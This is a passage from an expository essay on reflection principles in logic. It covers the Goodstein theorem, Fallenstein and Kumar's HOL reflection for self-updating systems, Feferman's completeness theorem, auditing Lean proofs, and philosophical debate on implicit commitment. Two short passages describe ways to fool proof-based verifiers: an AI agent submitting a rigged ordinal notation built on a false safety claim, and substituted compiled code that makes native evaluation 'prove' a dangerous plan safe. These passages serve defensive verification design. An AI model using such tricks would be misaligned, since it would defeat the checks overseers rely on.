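
Line 2 is an axiom of uniform reflection. Line 1 needs a proof in PA. That proof can't rely on PA being able to retrace each run, because that assumes the run is finite, so it uses a method of Gerhard Gentzen's instead. For each n, the ordinals start below some tower of ωs. For a tower of any given height, PA can prove that such a sequence of ordinals can't go down for ever. Each extra level of the tower requires induction on a more complicated formula, so no single PA proof covers all heights. But there is a recipe that produces the proof for each height, and PA can prove that the recipe always works.

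Neither Con(PA) nor local reflection, which has the axiom □P → P for each sentence P, would be enough to close the gap. If PA proves P, this axiom adds nothing. If PA doesn't prove P, the axiom follows from the fact that a search for a PA proof of P never succeeds. Suppose adding some facts of this kind would let PA prove that the Goodstein program always halts. We could then change the program to also run those searches and halt if one succeeds, and PA alone could prove that the changed program always halts. But the searches never succeed, so the changed program runs as long as the original, and PA can't prove that a program that runs that long always halts.

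### Building a reflection principle in HOL

One can derive reflection from an assumption about a very large set instead of adding it directly as an axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar did this in the proof assistant HOL4 in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015).

Their method uses two copies of higher-order logic. *Outer HOL* is the logic that HOL4 uses. *Inner HOL* is a description of the same logic within outer HOL, which represents formulas and proofs as data. Ramana Kumar and others had already proved in outer HOL that inner HOL is sound, meaning that everything provable in inner HOL is true in every model of its axioms. A *model* is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, that makes the axioms true.

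The soundness theorem is no help unless a model exists. If inner HOL were inconsistent, it would have no models, and the theorem would be trivially true. Outer HOL can't prove that a model exists, because that would prove its own logic consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume the existence of a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*. A cardinal is the size of a set, and a cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

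- κ is larger than the set of whole numbers.
- If a set is smaller than κ, the set of all its subsets is also smaller than κ.
- Combining fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, always gives a set smaller than κ.

The size of the set of whole numbers meets the last two conditions, because a finite set has finitely many subsets and the union of finitely many finite sets is finite. An inaccessible cardinal also meets them but is larger. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal provides a model of ZFC, so ZFC would then prove its own consistency.

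HOL doesn't need such a large set, since ZFC alone can prove HOL consistent. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that they assume more than they need. They had already written down the properties of sets the model requires, and deriving these from a well-studied axiom helped confirm that they had written them correctly.

A formula that is true in the model might still mean something different there. For example, the model might interpret "overflow" in a way that has nothing to do with the outer definition. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that takes a formula, builds a model in which its terms match their outer counterparts, and proves that they match. Outer HOL can then argue as follows:

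1. Inner HOL proves that the tank never overflows.
2. By the soundness theorem, this is true in the model.
3. The statement means the same in the model as it does in outer HOL.
4. So the tank never overflows.

Assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists, Fallenstein and Kumar derive the rule "if inner HOL proves P, then P". The rule holds for almost any P, and when P is false, it implies that inner HOL doesn't prove P. It excludes statements that mention the large set used to build the model, since the model can't contain a copy of that set. Fallenstein and Kumar also derive a uniform version of the rule, which would cover the Goodstein argument.

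MIRI's announcement of the result, *New paper*, reports that building the software revealed difficulties that the theory hadn't. The most important came from definitions that apply to many types of object at once.

### An inaccessible cardinal for each update

Fallenstein and Kumar intended the rule for systems that replace themselves. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install a new version of itself.

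The simpler design never changes the code that handles updates. The system installs a new version only if it has a proof that the version is safe until the next update and has checked that the update code is unchanged. The designers need the reflection rule only once, when they prove the whole design safe.

If an update may also change the update code, its proof has to show that the new code will approve only safe versions. That proof needs reflection too. But the rule covers only proofs from HOL's ordinary axioms, which don't include the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. If the inner proofs may assume one inaccessible cardinal, the outer proof has to assume two, and in general, if they may assume n, it has to assume n + 1.

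*Model polymorphism* allows every version to use the same rule. Let I(t) mean that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and all the later versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that

for every t, if I(t), then Safe(t, v).

The designers prove directly that the first version is safe until its first update. To show that it is safe through t + 1 updates, they assume I(t + 1):

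1. If the first version installs v, there is a proof of the statement above.
2. The largest of the t + 1 inaccessible cardinals provides a model of HOL that still contains the other t, so I(t) is true in that model.
3. The proof is valid in the model, so Safe(t, v) is true there, and therefore also outside it.
4. One update and t more make t + 1.

The developer of v can use the same argument to permit further updates. Each update uses up one inaccessible cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, much as the agent in the earlier theory K counted down its steps.

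To conclude that the system is safe through any number of updates, the designers have to assume I(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that assuming a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of cardinal, would be more than enough. An engineer who needs only a million updates could assume a million inaccessible cardinals, though it's hard to see why anyone who accepts a million would reject one more.

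This approach could also relax Milawa's rule that a new proof checker may accept only what the old one could have proved. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest instead requiring a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would let the new checker prove more than the old one. They left this for future work, along with building a system that modifies itself.

### Adding reflection again and again

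The layers of reflection described earlier, each added for the theory before it, can continue past infinity. Layer ω comes after all the finite layers and combines them, and layer ω + 1 adds reflection for layer ω. Turing studied such sequences in 1939. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) explains what he and the logician Solomon Feferman found.

A program must be able to recognise the axioms at each layer, so an infinite ordinal needs a *notation*, a program that describes how its layers are arranged. The same ordinal has many notations, and the resulting theories can prove different things.

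Turing showed that if a calculation can check whether any given number has property F, and every number does have it, then layer ω + 1 proves this for a suitable choice of notation. In 1962, Feferman proved that repeatedly adding uniform reflection to PA makes every true sentence of arithmetic provable, a result known as Feferman's completeness theorem. He also showed that local reflection isn't enough.

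This depends mostly on the choice of notation, so it isn't a way around Gödel's theorem. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, it can be "proved" with a theory G that starts with PA and goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards. Each time a number is the sum of two primes, G gets the next ordinary layer. If some number isn't, G gets the axiom Con(G) instead. Gödel's method of self-reference allows the definition of G to refer to G.

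If the conjecture is true, G is just the ordinary layer ω. The next layer adds reflection for G, which implies Con(G), and it can then prove the conjecture:

1. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is false.
2. Then Con(G) is one of G's axioms, so G proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, G is inconsistent.
4. But G is consistent, by reflection. So the conjecture is true.

Every step is valid, but the argument should not convince anyone. If the conjecture is false, G is inconsistent and reflection for G is false. We can know that G is the harmless layer ω, and that adding reflection for it is safe, only if we already know that the conjecture is true. Pakhomov and colleagues describe similar but much more tangled tricks in Feferman's original proof.

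They also found how many layers are necessary, which depends on how often a statement alternates between "for every" and "there is". For example, the twin prime conjecture says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. If the conjecture is true, some arrangement of ω + 1 layers is enough to prove it.

No single notation works for every truth, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a notation is genuine. Feferman found infinite sequences of notations that lead to every arithmetical truth, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that even definitions far more powerful than any computer program can't specify one. Feferman emphasised that these theorems are little help in discovering new truths.

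A verifier that accepted any notation an AI agent proposed could therefore add a false axiom without detecting it, because the agent could submit a theory like G, built around a false claim of safety. A safer design fixes one natural system of notations in advance, such as the towers of ω from the Goodstein proof. The number of layers is then a reasonable measure of a theory's strength, but theories built this way can't prove every truth.

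Fallenstein and Kumar mention that the proof assistant Nuprl has been extended with a similar rule. Each use of the rule has a level and may rely only on proofs that use the rule at lower levels.

### What Lean already assumes

Lean's logic already includes assumptions like those Fallenstein and Kumar had to add to HOL. Every object in Lean has a type, and types belong to larger types called universes. There is no largest universe, and much of Lean's strength comes from this.

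Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 how strong Lean's logic is. According to his summary in the Zulip Chat Archive (2021), a record of discussions among Lean users, Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC remains consistent after adding the axioms "there is at least one inaccessible cardinal", "there are at least two" and so on. Lean 4 has since added features that his proof doesn't directly cover.

Two theories, such as PA and PA plus the negation of Con(PA), can be equally consistent without being equally trustworthy. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) rules out this kind of difference between Lean and Carneiro's extension of ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. It shows that both prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Somebody who accepts those cardinals and sees a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture should therefore believe the conjecture,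 provided the proof checker works properly.

### Auditing a Lean proof

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a proof uses, including those used by any theorem it relies on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, an ordinary finished proof should list no axioms except these three:

- **Propositional extensionality.** Two statements that imply each other are equal.
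- **Quotient soundness.** When somebody forms a new type by treating related objects as the same, those objects become equal in the new type.
- **Choice.** If a type has at least one member, Lean can pick one.

If a proof has a gap, the list includes `sorryAx`. Any axiom that the proof's author has added appears under its own name.

The list helps catch cheating, but it doesn't show how much mathematics a proof assumes. When Boldt asked in *What can we prove* (2025) which axioms Lean uses, James Hanson replied that "axiom" has a narrower meaning in type theory than usual. Lean can prove Con(PA) "without any axioms" because much of its strength comes from its rules for types.

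A short list of axioms can be misleading. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) proves in Lean that ZF is consistent, using only two universes above the one for statements. The theorem's one assumption is that every statement is either true or false. Because this is a hypothesis of the theorem, Lean doesn't list it as an axiom and reports that the proof depends on none. By Gödel's theorem, ZF can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so a proof with an empty list can still rely on a system stronger than ZF.

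The list does show when a proof uses *native evaluation*. Normally, Lean's kernel works through every calculation in a proof. Native evaluation speeds this up by compiling the calculation into machine code, running it and trusting the result. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and any faster code that a library's author has substituted for a function. Lean doesn't prove that the substituted code behaves the same as the original function.

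Suppose a function checks whether a plan ever overfills the tank. An attacker could leave the function's definition correct but attach compiled code that always returns "safe". Native evaluation would then "prove" that a dangerous plan is safe.

Up to version 4.28.0, all proofs that used native evaluation listed the same general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. *Heads up* (Breitner, February 2026) announced that Lean's two main tools for native evaluation would instead add a separate axiom for each calculation, and the change took effect in version 4.29.0. An auditor can see exactly what each axiom states, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* (edition for version 4.34). In the tank example, the list would include an axiom that the checking function returns "safe" for this particular plan, and the auditor would still have to find out whether that is true.

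Independent checkers can't repeat these calculations because they don't have Lean's compiler. According to Kim Morrison (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Lean's main mathematics library, Mathlib, doesn't allow `native_decide`, the usual tool for native evaluation.

The list also can't show bugs in the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes one that led both the kernel and the independent checker nanoda to accept a proof of False.

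For dangerous cases, including "unaligned AI", the Lean Language Reference advises users to write the theorem in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, checks that it proves the trusted statement, and can run it through more than one proof checker. Users still have to assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the isolation works, that the checkers don't share a bug, and that the trusted file states the right theorem.

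### How much strength do proofs need?

Most proofs seem to need far weaker axioms than Lean provides. In 1999, the logician Harvey Friedman conjectured that *elementary function arithmetic* (EFA) can prove every theorem published in the *Annals of Mathematics* that is only about finite objects. EFA is much weaker than PA. It has addition, multiplication and powers, but it allows induction only for properties you can check by searching up to a fixed limit.

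Some evidence supports the conjecture. In 1994, for example, Charalampos Cornaros and Costas Dimitracopoulos showed that a theory of this strength can prove the prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. But the conjecture also covers Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the *Annals* in 1995, and nobody has written out a proof of it in EFA.

A mathematician's tools can be much stronger than the theorem requires. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that Wiles's proof didn't use inaccessible cardinals. Buzzard's proof will be in Lean, whose logic matches ZFC with inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro has considered processing Lean proofs automatically to show that they don't need these cardinals, but Buzzard reports that this is hard because universes appear everywhere.

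Friedman's conjecture covers only theorems published in one journal, so Goodstein's theorem doesn't refute it. Friedman himself has constructed statements about finite objects that can't be proved without large cardinals.

Stronger axioms can also make proofs shorter. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski showed in 1971 that if PA can't prove a sentence, adding it as an axiom shortens the proofs of some statements that PA could already prove, and no computable function bounds how much shorter they get. A verifier with limited time might therefore benefit from a stronger axiom even for statements that PA can prove, but the proofs engineers need may not be among those that get much shorter.

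The clearest use for extra strength is still to show that another verifier's conclusions are true. A verifier that uses Lean could already prove that the arithmetic statements proved by a successor using PA, HOL or ZFC are true. It would need a new axiom to prove the same about a successor that uses all of Lean's logic.

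## Does accepting a theory justify accepting that it is sound?

Someone who relies on Lean's logic every day might think that an axiom stating that the logic is sound needs no further argument, since it would be odd to trust what Lean proves but doubt that whatever it proves is true. Philosophers call this idea the *implicit commitment thesis*. It states that anyone who accepts a theory is thereby committed to its consistency and its reflection principles, even though the theory proves neither. The thesis offers *intrinsic justification* for new axioms, which means support drawn from the concept an axiom describes or from what one already accepts.

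*Reflecting and unfolding* (Cantini, 2021) traces the question to Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s and to Feferman's systematic answers from the 1960s onwards. The philosopher Walter Dean later named the implicit commitment thesis while arguing against it. The thesis is still disputed. Halbach said in a March 2026 talk, *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, that he suspected implicit commitment was a delusion.

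Halbach counts people as accepting a theory only if they use it to make claims of their own and are willing to call those claims true. Mathematicians constantly use the axioms of group theory without accepting them in this sense. Those axioms describe many different structures, so nobody asks whether they are simply true.

### The argument from truth

The usual argument for the thesis, applied to PA, goes like this:

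1. All of PA's axioms are true.
2. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. So, by induction on the length of proofs, everything that PA proves is true. (This is the step in doubt.)
4. So if PA proves P, then P.

Step 3 uses induction on the property "every PA proof with n lines ends in a truth". By Tarski's theorem, PA's language can't express this property, so PA has no induction axiom for it. A person can therefore accept every axiom of PA without accepting this use of induction.

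To make the argument, we must add a concept of truth, with axioms such as "'A and B' is true exactly when A is true and B is true". These axioms alone prove nothing new about numbers. PA's reflection principles follow only if we also allow induction on statements about truth.

Most people who accept PA would probably also accept induction for formulas containing a truth predicate, since they never thought of induction as tied to one formal language, but they would then be accepting more than PA. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, points out that the commitment to PA's soundness is then no longer implicit, because it follows from PA together with a theory of truth, and that the question becomes what justifies that theory. Halbach thinks we prove soundness informally and then forget the assumptions we added to do so.

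### The argument from certainty

Brauer defends the thesis without using a concept of truth. He calls a claim mathematically certain if there are no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical doubts about whether numbers exist don't count. His argument has two premises:

1. It is certain that if a theory's axioms hold and P is provable from them, then P holds.
2. If it is certain that A implies B, and A is certain, then B is certain.

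So if the axioms are certain, so is the claim that if P is provable from them, then P. This gives local reflection for the theory. Brauer stays neutral on uniform reflection, partly because that principle assumes that every object the theory describes has a name.

His example of a certain theory is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has a few basic axioms about addition, multiplication and order but no induction. Gödel's theorem applies even to Q.

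For Q, however, the first premise is already as strong as the conclusion. Once somebody accepts Q's axioms, the condition "if the axioms hold" can be dropped, which leaves the reflection principle itself. Q can't prove its reflection principles, so it can't prove the premise either. Anyone who accepts the premise is relying on something besides Q, namely that the rules of logic never lead from truths to falsehoods. This assumption is hard to doubt, but Halbach replies that soundness still needs a proof, because logicians have made bad mistakes even in writing down rules of inference.

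Brauer doubts that his argument extends to theories that are justified but less than certain. Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons for his axioms until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to show that they were inconsistent. Inconsistent axioms prove that 0 = 1, so if justified axioms always justified whatever anyone could prove from them, Frege would have been justified in believing that 0 = 1, which nothing can justify.

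Someone can also trust each axiom of a theory without trusting that all of them are true, just as an author can believe every sentence of a book and still expect it to contain a mistake somewhere. Certainty rules this out, but many people would hesitate to claim certainty for strong theories. Brauer mentions somebody who is certain of Zermelo's original set theory but not of replacement, an axiom scheme that ZFC adds to it. His argument gives that person no reason to accept reflection for ZFC.

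### Two conditions that imply reflection

Both arguments leave it unclear what "committed" means. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, build on a formal theory of commitment that they had published a year earlier. They write I(T) for the set of sentences that a person who accepts T is committed to. They don't define I(T) completely, but they require it to meet two conditions:

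- **Invariance.** Suppose an efficient procedure turns every proof in T into a proof of the same sentence in U, and a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove that it does. Then everything in I(T) is also in I(U).
- **Reflection.** Suppose the same weak theory proves that F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all axioms of T. Then I(T) contains "for every n, F(n)".

Invariance is the assumption that commitments don't depend on which axioms are used to present the theory. The second condition is the assumption that a person who can see that every instance of a claim is an axiom will accept the general claim. We can call this the generalisation condition, to avoid confusion with reflection principles.

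Each condition is nearly harmless alone. Invariance holds if people are committed only to what T proves. For a theory such as PA, whose axioms follow a few fixed patterns, the generalisation condition leads to no new theorems about numbers. Together, though, they imply uniform reflection. The proof starts from explicit reflection, which PA can already prove. Take any formula F:

1. For each pair of numbers m and n, PA proves "if m is the number of a PA proof of F(n), then F(n)".
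2. Let PA′ be PA with all these sentences added as axioms. PA already proves each of them, so a procedure can turn any PA′ proof into a PA proof. By invariance, everything in I(PA′) is also in I(PA).
3. The sentences are all axioms of PA′. By the generalisation condition, I(PA′) contains "for all m and n, if m is the number of a PA proof of F(n), then F(n)".
4. By line 2, I(PA) contains this too, and it is uniform reflection for F.

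The two conditions don't force anyone to accept more than this, because the consequences of PA plus uniform reflection already satisfy both.

The doubtful step is applying the generalisation condition to PA′. The condition seems reasonable for PA's original axioms, since people who accept induction usually accept it as a general pattern. But the extra sentences are axioms of PA′ only because we added them after noticing that PA proves each one. Someone could accept each sentence because of its own proof without having a view about all of them together. In effect, the two conditions require us to accept a general claim whenever we can show that PA proves every instance. Halbach cites Feferman's result that an axiom scheme to this effect is equivalent to uniform reflection over PA, so a sceptic about one has little reason to accept the other.

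The proof also works for unsound theories. A person who accepts PA plus the negation of Con(PA) is committed to that theory's consistency, which the theory refutes. Their commitments are then inconsistent and entail every sentence. So the result shows what accepting a theory commits a person to, but we still need a reason to accept the original theory.

Every whole number has a numeral, but ZFC's language has no names for sets, so the commitments we find for ZFC depend on which names we add. Łełyk and Nicolai show that if we add names for the whole numbers only, ZFC's commitments include its consistency, local reflection, and uniform reflection for statements about whole numbers. If we add a name for every set, the generalisation condition produces nothing new. The names don't appear in ZFC's axioms, so a proof that uses one would work just as well for any other set, and ZFC can already prove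 the general claim. Łełyk and Nicolai therefore reject that approach and look for a condition that compares theories in different languages by translating between them.

### Dean's objection

Dean argues that some coherent views of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. He calls such a theory *epistemically stable*. Colclough (2024) explains that this is incompatible with the implicit commitment thesis, because a person with such a view could rationally accept the theory without accepting anything it doesn't prove.

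One of Dean's examples is finitism, the view that mathematics should deal only with finite objects and procedures. According to William Tait's influential account, the finitist's theorems are exactly those of *primitive recursive arithmetic* (PRA), a theory about functions that can be calculated by repeating simpler steps a known number of times. For example, addition repeats "add 1", and multiplication repeats addition.

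Adding uniform reflection to PRA gives PA, and *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) describes similar results for weaker forms of reflection and induction. PA allows induction on properties that no finite calculation can check, which a finitist refuses to accept. If accepting PRA committed people to uniform reflection, no one could consistently hold finitism.

Brauer replies that a finitist never accepts PRA as a whole. PRA's axioms cover every primitive recursive function, and on Tait's account the finitist has no general concept of a function. They can accept each axiom when they meet it, but they can't recognise the complete list as something they accept. Brauer's version of the thesis requires a description of the axioms that the person can understand and agree to, so it doesn't apply to the finitist.

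This saves the thesis by narrowing it. Brauer has to allow that someone can accept every axiom of a theory without being committed to its reflection principles. Dean's example may also rest on a mistake about finitism. In *FINITISM = PRA?*, Schirn and Niebergall (2005) argue that Tait's claim about the finitist's theorems is untenable.

Dean's other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA contains exactly the truths we can perceive from our grasp of the whole numbers. Con(PA) is written as a statement about numbers, but we see that it is true only by understanding that it encodes a claim about proofs, so Isaacson thinks it depends on a hidden concept that isn't arithmetical.

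Brauer imagines a very intelligent animal that understands PA's axioms and reasons with them but has no general concept of a proof. He concedes that this animal wouldn't be in a position to accept PA's reflection principles, so he restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept. These include people, or at least people who have studied enough mathematics.

*The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2019) divides the commitments that come with accepting a theory into two parts. Everyone who accepts the theory has to accept a fixed core, which Brauer describes as roughly a theory of truth that proves nothing new about numbers. Whether they should also accept reflection depends on why they accepted the theory. A finitist can accept the core without reflection, while someone who thinks PA describes a definite structure has reason to accept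 both.

That seems the best response to Dean, and it concedes his main point. Accepting a theory's axioms doesn't settle whether someone is justified in accepting that the theory is sound, because two people can accept the same axioms for different reasons, and some may not even think the axioms are true. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* compares the commitments of people who use a theory only as an instrument with those of people who treat it as a foundation.

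### Trust without evidence

Perhaps we don't need evidence that a theory is sound. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright have argued that people are sometimes entitled to trust a claim without evidence for it. In Wright's account, this can happen when an inquiry presupposes the claim, there is no good reason to doubt it, and any attempt to justify it would depend on further claims that are no more secure. A theory's consistency seems to meet these conditions. Working in an inconsistent theory would be pointless because it would prove everything, and by Gödel's theorem, any proof that a theory is consistent has to use something the theory can't prove.

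Martin Fischer, Leon Horsten and Carlo Nicolai applied this idea to truth in *Hypatia's Silence* (2021). According to *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026), their criterion of trust requires a theory of truth to be consistent with its own reflection principles. Two leading theories of truth that use ordinary logic fail this test, so Fischer, Horsten and Nicolai use a weaker logic, in which "P is true" and P are always interchangeable.

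Ordinary logic doesn't allow this because of sentences like "this sentence is not true". If it is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. The weaker logic blocks the step from there to a contradiction. It also simplifies reflection by making uniform reflection equivalent to the single statement "everything the theory proves is true", as *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) shows. The two aren't always equivalent in ordinary logic.

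Entitlement covers more theories than Brauer's argument does, because it doesn't require certainty, but it gives a weaker result. Frege was arguably entitled to trust his axioms until Russell's letter arrived, even though they were inconsistent. Halbach complains that the approach replaces a proof with a trick, and says he wouldn't accept it from a student in a logic exam.

Cezary Cieśliński gives a different account, using a formal theory of which sentences are *believable*, meaning that there is normally good reason to accept them. If somebody accepts a theory T, the main rules are:

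- Everything T proves is believable.
- If P and "if P, then Q" are both believable, so is Q.
- If F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on are all believable, so is "for every n, F(n)".

These rules quickly make uniform reflection believable. T proves every case of explicit reflection, so each case is believable. By the third rule, the general statement is believable too. Somebody who follows this reasoning has a reason to accept uniform reflection, though not a conclusive one.

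*Reflecting on believability* analyses this account in detail and prefers it to its main rivals, but finds that the account fails to support the view Cieśliński wanted to defend, that the notion of truth adds little to what we know.

Cieśliński's third rule serves the same purpose as the two conditions of Łełyk and Nicolai, and we can question it in the same way. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, "this ticket will lose" is believable for every ticket because each will almost certainly lose, yet one of them will win. Mathematical proof is much more reliable than a guess about a lottery, but the rule applies to anything believable, including claims whose only support is a theory that might be wrong.

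### Repeating the step

If accepting PA commits us to reflection for PA, we have accepted a new theory, PA plus reflection, and the thesis should apply to that theory too. Łełyk and Nicolai follow this reasoning through layers of reflection numbered by ordinals. They prove that a theory's commitments include every layer below ω², the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and conjecture that the same method reaches at least ω^ω.

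Brauer also accepts the repetition, because his argument makes each new theory as certain as the last. An odd consequence is that we can never be certain that a given list of axioms, which a program can recognise, implies exactly the claims that are mathematically certain. If we were, the list's consistency would also be certain, but by Gödel's theorem the list couldn't imply it.

In practice, the process seems to have a limit. We shouldn't rely on a layer until we have shown that counting down from its place in the order must always come to an end. PA can show this for every ordinal below ε₀. The theories we reach that way can show it for larger ordinals, which lets us add more layers. According to Halbach, if we start from PA and add new concepts of truth as we go, this ends at an ordinal called Γ₀, which is much larger than ε₀. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* notes that *Hypatia's Silence*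 reaches the same limit. In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte each found that Γ₀ is the limit of predicative mathematics, which takes the whole numbers as given and defines each set only in terms of what it has already defined.

Our confidence doesn't have to fall as we add layers, because if PA's axioms are true, so is every layer built on them in a genuine order. Someone who is 99% confident that PA's axioms are all true should be at least that confident in the hundredth layer.

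With other theories, repeated reflection can end in a contradiction. Halbach's main example starts with PA and adds three axioms about truth. "Not P" is true exactly when P isn't, "P and Q" is true exactly when both are, and "for every n, F(n)" is true exactly when every F(n) is. The sentences P, Q and F(n) may themselves be about truth. This theory proves nothing new about numbers and looks reasonable. Layer 1 adds the axiom "everything the original theory proves is true", layer 2 adds "everything layer 1 proves is true", and so on.

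The contradiction comes from an argument that Vann McGee published in 1985. It uses an endless list of sentences: S, "S is true", "'S is true' is true", and so on. Gödel's method lets us choose S so that it says "at least one sentence on this list isn't true".

1. Suppose every sentence on the list is true. Then S is true, so for some sentence X on the list, "X isn't true" is true. It follows that "X is true" isn't true. But "X is true" is also on the list, which contradicts the supposition. So at least one sentence on the list isn't true, which is what S says. Layer 1 can carry out this argument, so it proves S.
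2. Layer 2 proves that S is true, layer 3 proves that "S is true" is true, and each later layer adds the next sentence.
3. Layer ω, which combines these layers, proves of each sentence on the list that it is true, and it also proves that one of them isn't. This is not yet a contradiction, because every proof uses only finitely many layers.
4. Layer ω + 1 adds that everything layer ω proves is true. Every sentence on the list is therefore true, which contradicts S.

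Everything that layer ω proves about numbers is correct, so checking its arithmetic could not reveal the problem. Halbach gives another example, a theory that fails after a single step. It uses infinitely many concepts of truth, each of which applies only to sentences about the ones after it. All its theorems about numbers are true, but adding its own uniform reflection makes it inconsistent.

Halbach uses the name *overthinking objection* for the worry that accepting a reasonable theory could implicitly commit somebody to every sentence, including 0 = 1. He thinks it is still unclear how strong the objection is. A defender of the thesis can reply that theories with this consequence were never reasonable, but then has to explain what was wrong with them before anyone found the contradiction. Halbach is still looking for a natural theory that becomes inconsistent only after many rounds of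 local or uniform reflection.

These examples show that a theory can look acceptable and have correct arithmetic even though its reflection principles have unacceptable consequences. They don't cast doubt on reflection for PA, which has no axioms about truth. The belief that PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers justifies reflection for PA, and this belief is stronger than a willingness to use the axioms.

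People who believe that ZFC's axioms are true of sets can reason the same way, but this doesn't justify large cardinal axioms. If inaccessible cardinals exist, the sets below the smallest one form a model of ZFC in which every genuine layer of reflection for ZFC is also true, but which contains no inaccessible cardinal. So those layers can't prove that one exists, and accepting that axiom requires a different reason.

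## Can an axiom be justified by its consequences?

In his 1947 article on the continuum hypothesis (CH), expanded in 1964, Gödel described two kinds of support for axioms that go beyond ZFC. CH states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

One kind of support, called intrinsic, comes from the concept of set. Set theorists picture the universe of sets, V, as built in stages, where each stage V_α contains all the sets one can form from the members of earlier stages. Gödel thought this picture suggests continuing the stages further than ZFC can prove they go. One version of this idea is that any property of the whole universe must already hold at some stage. The universe is closed under taking subsets and unions in the way ZFC requires, so some stage should be too, which leads to an inaccessible cardinal. *On a form of intrinsic optimism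 in Set Theory* (2025) quotes Gödel's hope that a deeper understanding of such concepts would reveal further axioms.

The philosopher William Tait has argued that principles of this sort are all that the concept of set can justify. They are much weaker than the axioms in this section. Gödel suggested extrinsic justification for the stronger axioms. He thought there might be axioms "so abundant in their verifiable consequences" that we should accept them as we accept a well-established theory in physics, even if nothing in the concept of set requires them.

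In *Believing the Axioms. I*, the philosopher Penelope Maddy argued that mathematicians already rely on extrinsic reasons, and that the division between intrinsic and extrinsic support doesn't match the division between ZFC and other axioms. Ernst Zermelo, for example, defended the axiom of choice partly by listing theorems that need it. Anyone who rejects extrinsic reasons may therefore have to give up part of ZFC. In *Why believe infinite sets exist?*, Mărăşoiu (2018) goes further and argues that even the axiom of infinity lacks both intrinsic and extrinsic support.

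Maddy later defended a form of naturalism. In her view, set theorists should judge an axiom by how well it serves the goals of mathematics, without waiting for philosophers to settle whether sets exist. A critic can reply that mathematicians may disagree about which results are deep or fruitful.

### Games with infinitely many moves

Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, take turns naming whole numbers forever. Together they produce an infinite sequence, which set theorists treat as a real number. Before the game, the players agree on a set A of such sequences. Ann wins if their sequence is in A, and otherwise Bob wins. The set A is *determined* if one of them has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins however the other plays.

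If A is countable, meaning that its members can be put in a list, Bob has a winning strategy. On his nth move, he names a number different from the one the nth sequence on the list has in that position. The finished sequence then differs from every sequence in A.

The axiom of choice implies that some sets aren't determined, so set theorists claim determinacy only for sets that one can define. A *projective* set is one that can be built from closed sets by applying two operations finitely many times. (A closed set contains every sequence that its members approximate arbitrarily well.) One operation takes everything outside a set, and the other takes the set's shadow, like the shadow a solid object casts on a flat surface. *Projective determinacy* (PD) is the axiom that every projective set is determined.

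ZFC can prove a small part of projective determinacy (PD). In 1974, Donald Martin proved in ZFC that all Borel sets are determined, and Borel sets include most of the sets that come up in ordinary analysis. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove PD.

### What projective determinacy settles

PD matters because it settles questions that aren't about games, such as whether every uncountable projective set contains a *perfect* set (a nonempty closed set with no isolated points). A perfect set has as many members as there are real numbers, so a projective set that contains one can't be a counterexample to CH.

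Morton Davis connected this question to games in 1964. Take a set A of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Ann and Bob build a sequence together, but now Ann adds a finite, possibly empty block of digits on each turn, and Bob adds a single digit. Ann wins if the resulting sequence is in A.

1. Suppose Ann has a winning strategy. Every possible series of choices by Bob then leads to a sequence in A, and different choices lead to different sequences. These sequences form a perfect set inside A.
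2. Suppose Bob has a winning strategy, and take any sequence x in A. If Ann could always add a block that kept the game on x after Bob's reply, they would end up producing x and Ann would win. So at some position, whatever block of x she adds next, Bob's reply leaves x.
3. From that position on, each digit of x must be the opposite of the one that Bob's strategy would choose. The position therefore fixes the whole of x.
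4. There are only countably many positions, so A is countable.

If A is projective, PD implies that one of the two players has a winning strategy. So every projective set either is countable or contains a perfect set.

Applying PD to other games shows that every projective set is *Lebesgue measurable*, meaning that it has a well-defined length, area or volume. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to show that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and put back together as a ball twice the size. Because projective sets are measurable under PD, those pieces can't all be projective.

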